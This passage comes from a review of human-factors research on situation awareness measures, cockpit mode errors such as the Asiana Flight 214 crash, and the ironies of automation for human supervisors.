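Endsley's *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness* (2020) is a meta-analysis that compares self-ratings with SAGAT and SPAM. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a few of the studies she covered found moderate correlations between SART and the question-based measures, but most found no significant correlation. Endsley argues that this is because self-ratings reflect confidence and workload. One of her sources supports this explanation particularly well. It tested both the accuracy of people's answers and their confidence in them, and found that SART scores rose with confidence and fell with accuracy.

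SART's formula also includes an assumption about workload. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, and their awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose. SART could not have provided evidence for this finding because it subtracts demand from the score, so a harder task tends to lower the result whether or not the operator knows less.

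*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared SAGAT with SPAM, mainly on sensitivity, the percentage of studies in which a measure detected a difference that theory predicted, such as one between experts and novices or between two displays. SAGAT's sensitivity was 85.5 per cent across 152 studies, and 94 per cent in the 64 that followed the recommended procedure. Sensitivity was 64 per cent for SPAM and 73 per cent for other questions asked during the task.

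She also found that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in six of 15 studies, while none of 11 studies found either effect with SAGAT. She found no sign that SAGAT scores depend on working memory, which weakens the objection that blanking the screens makes it a memory test.

The most favourable evidence for SAGAT comes from Endsley, who devised it. Many other researchers ran the underlying experiments, which reduces the risk of bias, but she chose how to combine the results. Bakdash and colleagues point out that she counted a study as a success if at least one of its results was significant. A study that analyses ten SAGAT questions separately therefore has ten chances to succeed, while a SPAM study that reports one average response time has one. If the ten questions were independent and there were no real difference, about 40 per cent of such SAGAT studies would still find at least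 one significant result at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Part of the gap between 94 and 64 per cent may therefore come from the number of tests and not from the measures.

The evidence that SAGAT has no side effects is also weaker than it looks. If freezes caused detectable harm in one study out of five, 11 studies in a row would find none about 9 per cent of the time. And an unchanged performance score doesn't rule out a change in what people pay attention to, which is the effect that worried Sarter and Woods.

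More data can resolve most of this. Researchers could use SAGAT and SPAM in the same experiments, with the same number of questions and an analysis fixed in advance. They could also interrupt one group with questions about the pump and another with unrelated arithmetic, then introduce a pump failure and see which group notices. Until someone does this on a large scale, SAGAT is the best-supported choice for simulator work, and 85.5 per cent is a better guide than 94 to how it performs in typical use.

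### Whether awareness predicts performance

A good measure of awareness should also help predict how well people do their jobs. In her 2021 meta-analysis, Endsley reported average correlations with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 a perfect one.) She averaged only the results that were statistically significant or nearly so, arguing that "Not all SA is relevant to all performance measures."

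Bakdash and colleagues recalculated the figure using all 241 results reported in 38 of her 46 papers. The average correlation across the different measures fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Her filter had removed just over half of the results, which could only raise the average. The typical study had 24 participants, and in a sample that small only a fairly large correlation can reach significance, so discarding the other results guarantees a high average whatever the real correlation is. They also calculated that if the real correlation is 0.29, a study of that size has a 41 per cent chance of a significant result with one test and a 79 per cent chance of at least one with three.

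Their figure may still be too high, because they could not include 139 further results that were measured but either reported only as "not significant" or not reported at all.

Bakdash (2021) and five co-authors then carried out a full meta-analysis of 678 results from 77 papers, covering ten measures of situation awareness. The average correlation between situation awareness and performance was 0.26, which means that measured awareness accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in performance. The plausible range for an individual result ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so awareness predicted performance well in some settings and hardly at all in others. They concluded that improving situation awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. A more recent meta-analysis in *Ergonomics*, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), combined 265 results from 87 studies and also found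 a positive relationship, described in its abstract as moderate.

Even if awareness matters a great deal, we would expect its measured correlation with performance to be modest, because unreliable measurement lowers any correlation. In one study of nursing students, the internal consistency of SAGAT scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect. If we assume a reliability of 0.5 for the awareness score and 0.8 for the performance score, an observed correlation of 0.26 would imply a true correlation of about 0.41. This correction is rough, partly because SAGAT questions cover different facts, so answers to them need not be consistent.

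Automation also weakens the relationship between situation awareness and performance, because it can make an operator who has lost track of the situation look competent. An experiment that averages performance over an hour of smooth running will therefore find almost no correlation, though awareness may determine what happens in the one minute when the operator's actions matter. Some of the knowledge researchers ask about also has no bearing on the performance they measure.

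Endsley used that last point to justify her filter, and it is reasonable in itself. Her mistake was to decide which results were relevant after seeing which were significant. Researchers can instead write down their predictions beforehand, for example that operators who know the pump has stopped will open the bypass earlier, and that knowing the inlet temperature will make no difference. If the operators who know about the pump are no quicker, that is evidence against the claim that knowing its state matters for this task.

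A higher awareness score is at best a reason to expect better performance with an interface, and it can't replace measuring performance when choosing one. The test should include the failures and exceptions in which higher awareness ought to go with better performance.

### The charge of circularity

Some critics think the concept itself is flawed and that better measurement will not fix it. In 1995 the psychologist John Flach warned of a circular argument in which we infer that an operator lost situation awareness because she responded wrongly, then explain the wrong response by her loss of situation awareness. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel developed this criticism in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They argue that "loss of situation awareness", like "complacency", sounds like an explanation but only renames what happened, without breaking it down into anything more specific.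 In their view, because such terms fit every failure, no evidence could count against them.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure situation awareness separately from performance, because they can check a person's beliefs against the true state of the world. They also distinguished it from attention, memory, workload and decision-making. An operator may know exactly what is happening and still make a poor choice, or know nothing and choose well by luck. They considered the distinction useful in practice because a person who lacks awareness needs a different remedy from one who is overloaded.

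The reply to the circularity charge succeeds for experiments. Suppose a researcher freezes the simulation at 76 per cent, finds that an operator wrongly believes the pump is running, and then watches the operator let the tank overflow. The reasoning is not circular, because the researcher established the lack of awareness before the failure. The modest correlations that Bakdash and his co-authors found also count indirectly against the charge, since awareness and performance would correlate almost perfectly if they were the same thing.

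Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism is much stronger when applied to accident reports. Investigators usually have no measurement from before the event, and they know how it ended. Saying that the crew of Flight 610 lost situation awareness would add nothing to the fact that they lost control of the aircraft. It would also suggest that they had been careless with something they once had, although Boeing had never told them in its manuals that MCAS existed. Dekker has since warned that the phrase can become a way of accusing people after the fact.

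An investigator can avoid the problem by naming the specific knowledge that was missing, as in "The crew did not know that raising the flaps would allow MCAS to resume." This claim points to the manual and the displays, and another investigator could dispute it with a training record or a remark on the voice recorder. Once the investigator has named the missing fact, the term "situation awareness" adds little to the explanation, though it remains a convenient heading for a group of measurements.

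Experiments can test the theory if researchers commit to a prediction first, so the claim that no evidence could count against it needs qualifying. Endsley describes the link between awareness and performance as probabilistic, so a single aware operator who fails does not refute it. This is legitimate, and doctors make the same kind of claim about smoking and illness. It becomes a problem only if a low correlation across hundreds of results can also be explained away, and Bakdash and colleagues' complaint about filtering is fair on this point.

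### Awareness in people and in systems

SAGAT, SPAM and SART all treat awareness as something in one person's head, but in the theory of distributed situation awareness, which Neville Stanton and his colleagues set out in 2006, it belongs to the whole system of people and devices working on a task. Different members hold different parts, and no single person needs to know everything, provided that the right information reaches whoever needs it at the right time. In this theory, a gauge that displays the current pressure is part of the system's awareness in the same way as the engineer who reads it.

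Their method follows from the theory. They record what people say and do during a task, rather than quizzing individuals, and draw a network of the concepts involved. Links show how the concepts relate, and marks show who used each one and when. For the tank, the network might connect "level", "pump" and "drain". It could show that the control room used "level" and "drain", that only the maintenance crew used "pump", and that the two groups never exchanged the fact that linked these concepts.

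In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley answered that devices hold information but are not aware of anything. A display can show a pressure that nobody has noticed, or one that is wrong, and it cannot understand what the pressure means for the task. She also argued that her approach already covers teams. Each member needs to know what their role requires, and where roles overlap, members need to share an understanding of the situation. In her 2021 review, SAGAT-based scores for shared awareness predicted team performance.

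The night before the Lion Air crash illustrates both views. The engineer in Jakarta missed the fault after the captain left two key symptoms out of the maintenance log. Stanton's approach would identify the log as the point where the information was lost. A SAGAT-style test of the engineer would have shown that he was unaware of the stabiliser problem, but not where the information was lost. But someone still had to understand what a shaking column and a runaway stabiliser meant together, and no one involved did. Even if the log had included both symptoms, the engineer might still not have diagnosed the fault.

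*Situation awareness systems, states and processes* offers a way to combine the two views. It treats a person's knowledge, the process of acquiring it and the system that supplies it as dependent on one another, so a researcher can study any of them without denying the others. What counts as "the environment" then depends on where the researcher draws the boundary. The display, for example, is part of the environment when the researcher studies a single operator, but falls inside the boundary when the researcher studies the whole control room.

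Both sides agree about what a gauge does and differ only over whether to call it "aware", so no experiment can settle that question. But they also disagree about what to measure, and that disagreement can be tested. A researcher could put crews through the same emergencies, score each member with SAGAT, map the flow of information between them, and see which set of results better predicts how the crew performs. The distributed approach, though, lacks a standard score for this comparison. *Measuring Situation Awareness* found few tools for measuring a whole system's awareness, and most of the studies that claimed to measure it had built models of it instead.

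## Modes and automation surprises

The tank controller in the earlier examples follows one set of rules, but an airliner's automation has a set for each mode and changes modes in flight. Each component can be in only one mode at a time, but an aircraft has several components, so *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) describes the aircraft's status as a vector listing each component's mode.

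Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, quotes Boeing researchers who counted about 25 modes on a typical airliner, covering engine thrust, horizontal path and vertical path. If these were split 6, 8 and 11 among the three categories, they could combine in 6 × 8 × 11 = 528 ways. The automation rules out many of these combinations, but a pilot still has to read more than one active mode to predict what the aircraft will do. For example, if the automation is holding speed by raising and lowering the nose, the aircraft will climb at full power and descend at idle.

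### How modes change

*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes an airliner in which pilots use the same display to enter either a rate of descent or an angle of descent. The current mode determines how the computer interprets the number, and 2.5 degrees looks almost the same as 2,500 feet per minute. At a ground speed of 140 knots, an angle of 2.5 degrees is a descent of about 620 feet per minute. A pilot who wanted that angle but got 2,500 feet per minute would descend about four times as fast.

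A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the current one. Psychologists first studied mode errors in devices such as word processors, which change mode only when the user does something. Cockpit automation also changes mode without a command, so a pilot can make an error by not responding to the change.

| What triggers the change | Example | What a pilot needs to know to expect it |
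|---|---|---|
| The pilot's input | She presses a mode button | What the button does in the current mode |
| An event | The aircraft reaches its target altitude and levels off | The target, and how close the aircraft is to it |
| A protective limit | She commands too steep a climb, and the automation switches to a mode that keeps the airspeed safe | The limit, and which mode replaces hers |

Pilots sometimes change modes by accident. In a report that Rosenkrans quotes, a DC-9 captain describes how the first officer wiped the controls with a wet cloth and knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb. Neither pilot noticed until an alert went off 250 feet above their assigned altitude.

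The effect of an input can also depend on what happened just before it. Before a crash at Bangalore in 1990, the pilot put the aircraft into "open descent", a mode in which the engines idle, the automation controls speed by pitching the nose, and any altitude limits the crew programmed have no effect. Selecting a lower altitude was enough to enter this mode if the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target and already levelling off. At other times, the pilot also had to pull the altitude knob. Sarter and Woods infer that he did not realise the aircraft was within those 200 feet, so he had no reason to expect a new mode or to check for one. The crew discovered the mode ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

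### Three sources of mode problems

According to Degani and colleagues, mode problems arise when pilots misidentify the current mode, do not understand how it behaves, or cannot predict what the next transition will do.

A Boeing 737 crew had told the autopilot to turn to a heading of 325 degrees, but in the turbulent wake of another aircraft it switched to a mode that ignored the selected heading. The crew thought it was still following their instruction. According to the captain's report in Rosenkrans's article, they were about 70 degrees off course by the time air traffic control corrected them.

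Pilots can also read the mode correctly but misunderstand what it does. Boeing's researchers found that some pilots wrongly believed every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitudes from the programmed flight plan. A pilot who believes this could expect the aircraft to level off at an altitude where it won't.

According to Sarter and Woods's reconstruction, the Bangalore crash began with a mode transition that the pilot did not foresee. A researcher can test a pilot's mode awareness by freezing a simulator and asking which mode is active, what the aircraft will do at 10,000 feet, and what would make the mode change before then.

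Any of these problems can lead to an automation surprise. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a review of their own and others' research, Woods and Sarter (1998) report that the risk is greatest when the automation acts without an immediate command, the crew's mental model has gaps, and the feedback about what the automation will do next is weak. Crews usually discover the problem from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays. They notice, for example, that it has flown past the point where it should have started descending, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they have lost some of the time they needed to recover.

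### A simulated flight with planted problems

Sarter and Woods had surveyed pilots and watched them in training, so they knew which parts of the flight management system caused trouble. They built tasks, failures and questions about those parts into a simulated flight of about 60 minutes from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty airline pilots flew it individually in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and the other six were just finishing their training for the aircraft. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, and an observer recorded what each pilot did and said. The pilots answered questions during quiet parts of the flight, while the simulation kept running.

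Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, flying a holding pattern or setting up an instrument approach. The pilots did much worse on questions about unusual situations and the automation's behaviour.

| Probe | Pilots who failed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Abort a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 16 |
| Predict the two main mode indications during takeoff | 15 |
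| Say when the go-around mode becomes available during landing | 15 |
| Disengage the approach mode once the aircraft is following the landing beams | 14 |
| Explain how the automation controls speed in a "path" descent | 11 |
| Explain how it controls speed in a "speed" descent | 12 |
| Say where a "path" descent ends | 8 |
| Say where a "speed" descent ends | 11 |

The autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers automatically, caused the most failures. Below 64 knots on the takeoff run, it drives the engines to takeoff power. If a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, it moves them forward again. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection when they described how they would stop. Three of them remembered it when the experimenters asked directly. Sarter and Woods call this "inert knowledge" because the pilots could recite the fact but did not use it when it mattered.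 One of the four pilots who answered correctly was following what he believed was standard procedure and did not know the reason for it.

The experimenters tested pilots' knowledge of the approach mode by asking what they would do if air traffic control suddenly told them to turn or change altitude. Seven pilots knew no way to disengage the mode, and another seven named at least one method that would not work. Most of the latter thought they could press the approach button again. In a real emergency, they might have wasted time doing so before trying something else.

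The experimenters also cut off the glideslope signal. Its marker disappeared from the display, and some pilots took several minutes, by the observers' estimate, to notice even though they were looking straight at it. About 54 per cent of pilots could explain the consequences of losing the signal, and only 15 per cent knew what would happen if it failed below 1,500 feet. These percentages fit a group of 13, so some pilots may not have answered.

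Experience helped with some problems. Five of the six newly trained pilots entered a target at least once without activating a mode to pursue it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. All six new pilots failed to predict what would happen if they commanded an excessive rate of climb, but so did five of the experienced ones. Eight pilots, five of them experienced, engaged the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

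These counts do not show how often such problems occur in normal flights, because Sarter and Woods chose situations that they expected to be difficult. Many probes were also questions, and a pilot who answers incompletely might still do the right thing at the controls. The contrast with routine tasks is more informative, because the same pilots who flew the ordinary parts of the route well had large gaps in their knowledge that ordinary flying would rarely have revealed. Some pilots discovered these gaps themselves, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

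### Whether pilots look at mode indications

Questions can show what pilots don't know, but not whether they looked at the mode display. Sarter later joined Randall Mumaw of Boeing and Christopher Wickens in a study that recorded pilots' eye movements. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) reports that ten captains and ten first officers, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, took a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The experimenters put false mode indications on the display at three points, two for the aircraft's vertical path and one for the autothrottle. They also removed the glideslope indication and gave the crews clearances that forced the automation to change modes. After the flight, the pilots took a test of their mental models.

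The three researchers reported in 2007 that pilots looked at basic readings such as airspeed and altitude much more than at mode indications. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes that the automation made. At other times they looked at an indication without working out what it meant for the aircraft. Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that pilots can be aware of something without looking directly at it, so an eye tracker can also miss what they know.

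The SEEV model would predict that pilots look at airspeed and altitude more often than at the mode label, since airspeed and altitude change continuously while the label may stay the same for half an hour. But the label is often a pilot's best clue to what the aircraft will do next, so a pilot can know the current airspeed and altitude and still predict the aircraft's behavior poorly.

Boeing tried to make mode changes more noticeable by briefly drawing a green box around each new mode indication. Rosenkrans reports that, according to Boeing's researchers, pilots still missed 30 to 40 per cent of the changes. Rosenkrans also describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers caused the vertical mode to change without a command. The display showed each change in the normal way, yet 11 of 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

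### Redesigned indications

Hourizi and Johnson, in *Designing To Support Awareness*, tested whether animation could help people understand a change as well as notice it. They simulated the controls and main flight display of an Airbus A320 and asked 30 postgraduate students to manage a descent towards an airport to their right. Four times during each flight, the autopilot took the aircraft off course. The students had to report anything unexpected and correct the course.

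Ten students used the ordinary display. For another ten, the aircraft symbol throbbed whenever the autopilot intervened. For the last ten, the symbol first moved slightly in the opposite direction, as a cartoon character draws back before running. Before a right turn, for example, it drew back to the left. Each student faced four interventions, so each group had 40 chances to notice and correct a change.

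| Display | Interventions reported | Interventions corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Throbbing symbol | 25 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Symbol that draws back first | 19 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

Students with the throbbing symbol noticed the most interventions but corrected few of them. They could tell from the signal that something had happened, but not what. Students whose symbol drew back corrected nearly half of the interventions they reported.

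Hourizi and Johnson found that both animations significantly increased reports, but the differences in corrections were not significant. The result for reports is also less certain than it sounds, because comparing the published totals for each student gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the throbbing symbol but about 0.18 for the other animation, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Two students made seven of the nine corrections in the last group, and they may simply have been better at the task. The experimenters had also told everyone that the automation might intervene, a warning that pilots don't get on a normal flight.

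*Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019) describes a simpler approach: a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading reading to which a new mode applies. This puts the signal where pilots already look. In tests with 20 participants, eye movements differed and mental demand was lower than with the traditional display. The results are encouraging, but a stricter test would show participants a wrong mode and count how many noticed it.

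### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 carrying 291 passengers struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The following account comes mainly from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*.

The pilot at the controls was an experienced captain still learning to fly the 777. He had 33 hours on the type, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*, a news report on the board's public meeting. The instructor beside him had about 3,200, and a third pilot was observing. They were making a visual approach in clear weather.

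The crew accepted an instruction from air traffic control to keep up their speed until five nautical miles from the runway. They managed the descent badly and reached that point well above the normal glidepath. To get down faster, the captain selected flight level change, a mode in which the automation flies towards the altitude selected on the control panel. That altitude was 3,000 feet, and the aircraft was below it, so the automation began to climb. The captain did not announce the mode change, according to the NTSB investigator's presentation *Operational Factors*, and the instructor was busy setting the flaps at almost the same moment.

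The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This stopped the climb, but it also put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it leaves the levers wherever the pilot puts them and does not control airspeed. The primary flight display showed the change to HOLD, but none of the three pilots noticed it.

Roger Cox, a senior NTSB investigator, explains that Boeing included HOLD so that pilots could move the levers to adjust thrust briefly without disengaging the autothrottle, as they had to in older aircraft. In some other modes, an inactive autothrottle on the 777 "wakes up" and adds power if the aircraft becomes too slow, but in HOLD it does not. Plane & Pilot's *Asiana Flight 214* reports that the captain told investigators he had expected the autothrottle to come out of idle and keep the speed from falling too low.

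The crew then came close to restoring the speed protection by accident. Each pilot had a flight director, which displays steering guidance. With the autopilot off, having both flight directors off at once would have put the autothrottle into a mode that controls airspeed. The captain called for "flight director off", and the crew switched off each one, but never had both off at the same time. Pilots at the airline sometimes cycled the two switches informally, but the 777's manuals did not mention this practice. The crew thus had little chance of learning how the switches affected the engines, even though the safety of the approach depended on it.

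At 500 feet, the aircraft was slightly above the glidepath and its speed had just fallen to 137 knots, the correct speed for the approach. A pilot who glanced at the display at that moment would have seen the right number. But the engines were at idle and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of the required 700, so the speed was certain to keep falling. Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon an approach in this condition, but they continued.

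The crew realised they were too low and too slow at about 200 feet, when the aircraft was flying at 118 knots and had been descending about 300 feet every 15 seconds. At 90 feet and 110 knots, the instructor called out the speed and pushed the thrust levers forward for a go-around, but the aircraft could no longer climb away in time.

The probable causes identified by the NTSB included the captain's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control and the crew's handling of the descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and late go-around. It named fatigue and inadequate supervision as contributing factors. It also criticised Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training for inadequately describing the autothrottle and related systems, which made a mode error more likely.

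The crew could have prevented the crash without knowing anything about HOLD, because the airspeed was on the display throughout. But their belief about the autothrottle helps to explain why they did not watch the airspeed. A pilot who thinks the automation is maintaining the speed has less reason to expect it to change. The NTSB gave expectancy as one reason for the poor monitoring, along with workload, fatigue and reliance on automation.

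Unlike the Lion Air pilots, who had no display of MCAS, the Asiana crew had a label that showed the right mode, but they needed to notice it and remember an exception that few people in the industry understood.

### Better displays, fewer modes or more training

After the crash, Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have maintained a safe speed even in HOLD and asked the NTSB to recommend an audible warning, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. AirlineReporter's *Takeaways from the NTSB Asiana 214 Report* (2014) describes the board's requests to Boeing for a clear warning in the manual and a low-airspeed alert that accounts for the phase of flight. The board also made recommendations to Asiana about how its pilots enter and call out mode changes. These proposals cover the main remedies for mode problems, which are redesigning the automation, improving its displays and training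 its users.

Better displays can help because current labels describe the computer's state and leave the pilot to work out the consequences. "HOLD" is accurate, but a message such as "speed not protected" would have shown the captain what he needed to know. Sarter and Woods recommend displays that show what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. They also suggest signaling changes by sound or touch, since pilots' eyes are already busy. Rosenkrans describes official guidance from 2006 recommending that manufacturers highlight a newly engaged mode, for example by making it flash for ten seconds. Pilots missed changes despite Boeing's green box, which suggests that highlighting alone will not be enough.

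Reducing the number of modes deals with the problem earlier, because operators have fewer modes to learn and monitor. Boeing's researchers proposed a new system with seven modes for the whole flight and plain labels such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN". Experienced pilots already simplify how they use the automation. In Sarter and Woods's simulator, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots chose the simpler of two ways to join a radio course after takeoff, while five of the six new pilots chose the more elaborate one.

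But airlines fly their aircraft for decades, so new designs are slow to replace old ones. Most modes also have a purpose, as HOLD does, and customers may ask for them. Counting modes can be misleading too. If a designer combines two modes under one label but keeps both sets of rules, the pilot sees fewer labels but can no longer tell which rules apply. Engineers can use formal methods to search for such hidden differences. Asiana's proposal would have kept HOLD but removed its exception, so pilots would have had one less rule to remember.

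Airlines can start training at once on the aircraft they already have. Training can also teach pilots when to turn the automation off and fly by hand. According to the NTSB's presentation, Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and the captain needed more practice at flying manually. But training managers told Woods and Sarter that they lacked the time to teach everything about these systems, so pilots learned a few basic modes and picked up the rest on the job. On the job, a pilot may never meet the exceptions, or may first meet one in an emergency.

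Even instructors can have the same gaps. In an article published by Informa Markets, a participant in the NTSB's meeting on the crash recalls that the ground instructor who taught the Asiana captain's class did not understand the HOLD exception. Four years after the crash, the same writer asked a 777 captain at another airline whether the autothrottle would activate automatically in HOLD with the engines at idle, and the captain answered incorrectly. He was only one pilot, but the accident had made the exception widely known by then.

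None of these studies compares the three remedies directly. For a rule as dangerous as the HOLD exception, the strongest case is for removing it, because removal protects even a pilot who has never heard of the rule. A low-speed warning is next best, because it works whichever mode caused the problem, provided it sounds early enough for the engines to respond. Training is a weaker defence against a rare event, since a pilot has to remember the rule at the right moment, perhaps years after learning it. Airlines still need training for the modes that remain, and pilots should practise the unusual cases in a simulator, where they can safely discover what they don't know.

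## What supervisors lose when automation does more of the work

The captain of Asiana Flight 214, which crashed in 2013, had too little practice at flying by hand. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had described the general problem 30 years earlier. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators. Operators then have to handle the rare and difficult cases without the routine work that would have kept them in practice.

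### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing mainly about industrial plants. When experienced operators move a process to a new output level by hand, they make few adjustments and the output settles quickly, whereas with inexperienced operators it swings above and below the target. This kind of skill fades without use, so someone who has spent years watching an automatic controller may handle the plant like a beginner. If the output starts to swing after she takes over, she will struggle to tell whether the plant is faulty or she misjudged an adjustment. She is probably taking over because something has already gone wrong, so she needs more skill than the job used to require.

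Supervisors also lose knowledge of the plant. People retrieve facts more easily the more often they use them, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching without practice leaves them with facts they only half understand and soon forget. In 1983, Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them manually, and that later generations would not have this experience. Those earlier supervisors have now retired or are close to retirement.

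Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs time to find out what the plant is doing. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time they formed predictions and provisional decisions that they could use later. An operator who has to take over from automation immediately must act on whatever she can gather in a few seconds, even if every reading is on the screen.

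Operators also have trouble watching for faults. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge says that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a company installs a computer because it makes decisions faster and from more information than a person can, the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

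The half-hour limit applies less well to a whole job than to a single display. Few control room operators spend a shift watching one unchanging gauge, and other work may keep them alert. But that work also draws their eyes away from the gauge, and the SEEV model predicts that they will rarely look at a display they expect to stay the same.

Bainbridge calls a job of pure monitoring "very boring but very responsible". She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. Her final irony is that the most reliable automation may require the most training, because its operators get the least practice at intervening.

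### Four ways to fall out of the loop

A supervisor is out of the loop when she has lost track of a system because automation has been running it. In a 1995 paper, Endsley and Esin Kiris list several possible causes, which fall into four groups: less attention, passive instead of active thinking, changed feedback and fading skill. These can occur together, but the supervisor loses something different with each.

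The controller opens the tank's drain at 80 per cent if the pump is running. An operator who trusts the controller may stop looking at the pump light and so not know whether the pump is on. Or she may see that the pump is on and watch the drain open without working out how the two are connected, because the controller applies the rule for her. An operator whose skill has faded may understand the situation fully and still open the bypass valve too far.

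Automation can remove feedback by doing its job well. Suppose the tank develops a growing leak, and the controller holds the level at 60 per cent by opening the inlet valve another two percentage points every minute. If the valve started half open, the level graph will stay flat for 25 minutes. The valve will then be fully open, and the level will begin to fall because the controller can no longer compensate. An operator working by hand would have suspected a leak much sooner, because she would have had to keep opening the valve. Bainbridge describes this as automation camouflaging a failure, and recommends that the automatic system also monitor for unusual changes in the variables it controls.

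Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task using an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's rules to recommend or make decisions. They varied how much control people kept. The expert system then failed, and people had to decide for themselves. Those with lower situation awareness took longer to decide, and the level of control people had kept strongly influenced how much awareness they lost.

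A later meta-analysis converted these results into rank correlations. A rank correlation of 1 means that more automation always went with a higher rank on a measure, and −1 means that it always went with a lower one. For Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the correlation was −0.84 for both awareness and performance after the failure, and zero for workload. These correlations show how consistently awareness and performance declined as automation increased, but not how many seconds people lost.

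Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive thinking was the most likely cause of the lower awareness. If so, a passive supervisor who is still looking at the displays should do well on questions about present values and worse on questions about what those values mean. If her attention had lapsed, she should do badly on both. The explanation also fits the well-known finding that people remember words better if they have produced them than if they have only read them.

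If operators lose situation awareness because they are thinking passively, adding more readings to the screen will do little to help. They already see enough to understand the situation, but nothing in their job requires them to think about it.

### Stages and degrees of automation

"More automation" can mean several things. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed classifying automation by which part of a person's work it takes over. They distinguished four stages:

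| Stage | What the automation does | Example with the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Gathers and filters data | Highlights the level and the pump light |
| Information analysis | Combines the data into an assessment | Calculates that the tank will overflow in ten minutes |
| Decision and action selection | Chooses what to do | Recommends opening the bypass valve |
| Action implementation | Carries it out | Opens the valve |

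NASA slides reduce these to two questions, "what's going on?" and "what do we do?". Automation can also operate at different levels within each stage. When choosing an action, for example, it might list several options, select one and wait for the operator's approval, or act unless she objects.

The degree of automation combines stages and levels. It rises when the automation does more within a stage or takes on a later stage as well. This gives a ranking rather than a quantity, and it cannot rank every pair of systems. For example, it cannot rank a system that diagnoses faults entirely by itself but leaves all action to the operator against one that offers only a rough diagnosis but can also open valves.

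### The lumberjack effect

Wickens and his collaborators expect a higher degree of automation to improve performance while the automation works, but to make performance drop further when it fails. They call this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two co-authors looked for it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the result as support for the effect.

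| Measure | Studies | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit in routine work is better established than the losses. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 studies, showed no trend in four and rose in two. The average falls in awareness and in performance after a failure were both statistically significant, but only on a one-sided test, which checks for a change in just the expected direction. A one-sided test is defensible because the team had predicted the direction, but neither result would have reached the 5 per cent threshold on the usual two-sided test.

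The team also counted some operating errors, such as following bad advice from the automation, as signs of lost awareness. This raises the problem of circularity again.

The trade-off looked much sharper in six studies that compared automation that only supplies information with automation that also selects actions. In these studies, the average correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This suggests that people handle failures better if they have been choosing the actions themselves. But only two of the six studies measured performance after a failure, and both came from the same small group of researchers, two of whom also worked on the meta-analysis. It is plausible that the danger begins when automation starts selecting actions, but other laboratories need to test this.

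In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber studied intermediate levels of automation, which keep the operator involved while the computer does much of the work. Their experiment is one of the two in the meta-analysis in which awareness rose with the degree of automation, and workload rose as well. Across all 18 studies, Onnasch and her co-authors found no reason to think that a medium degree is always best. They recommend that operators keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where a return to manual control is a serious concern.

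### Whether the effect holds for professionals

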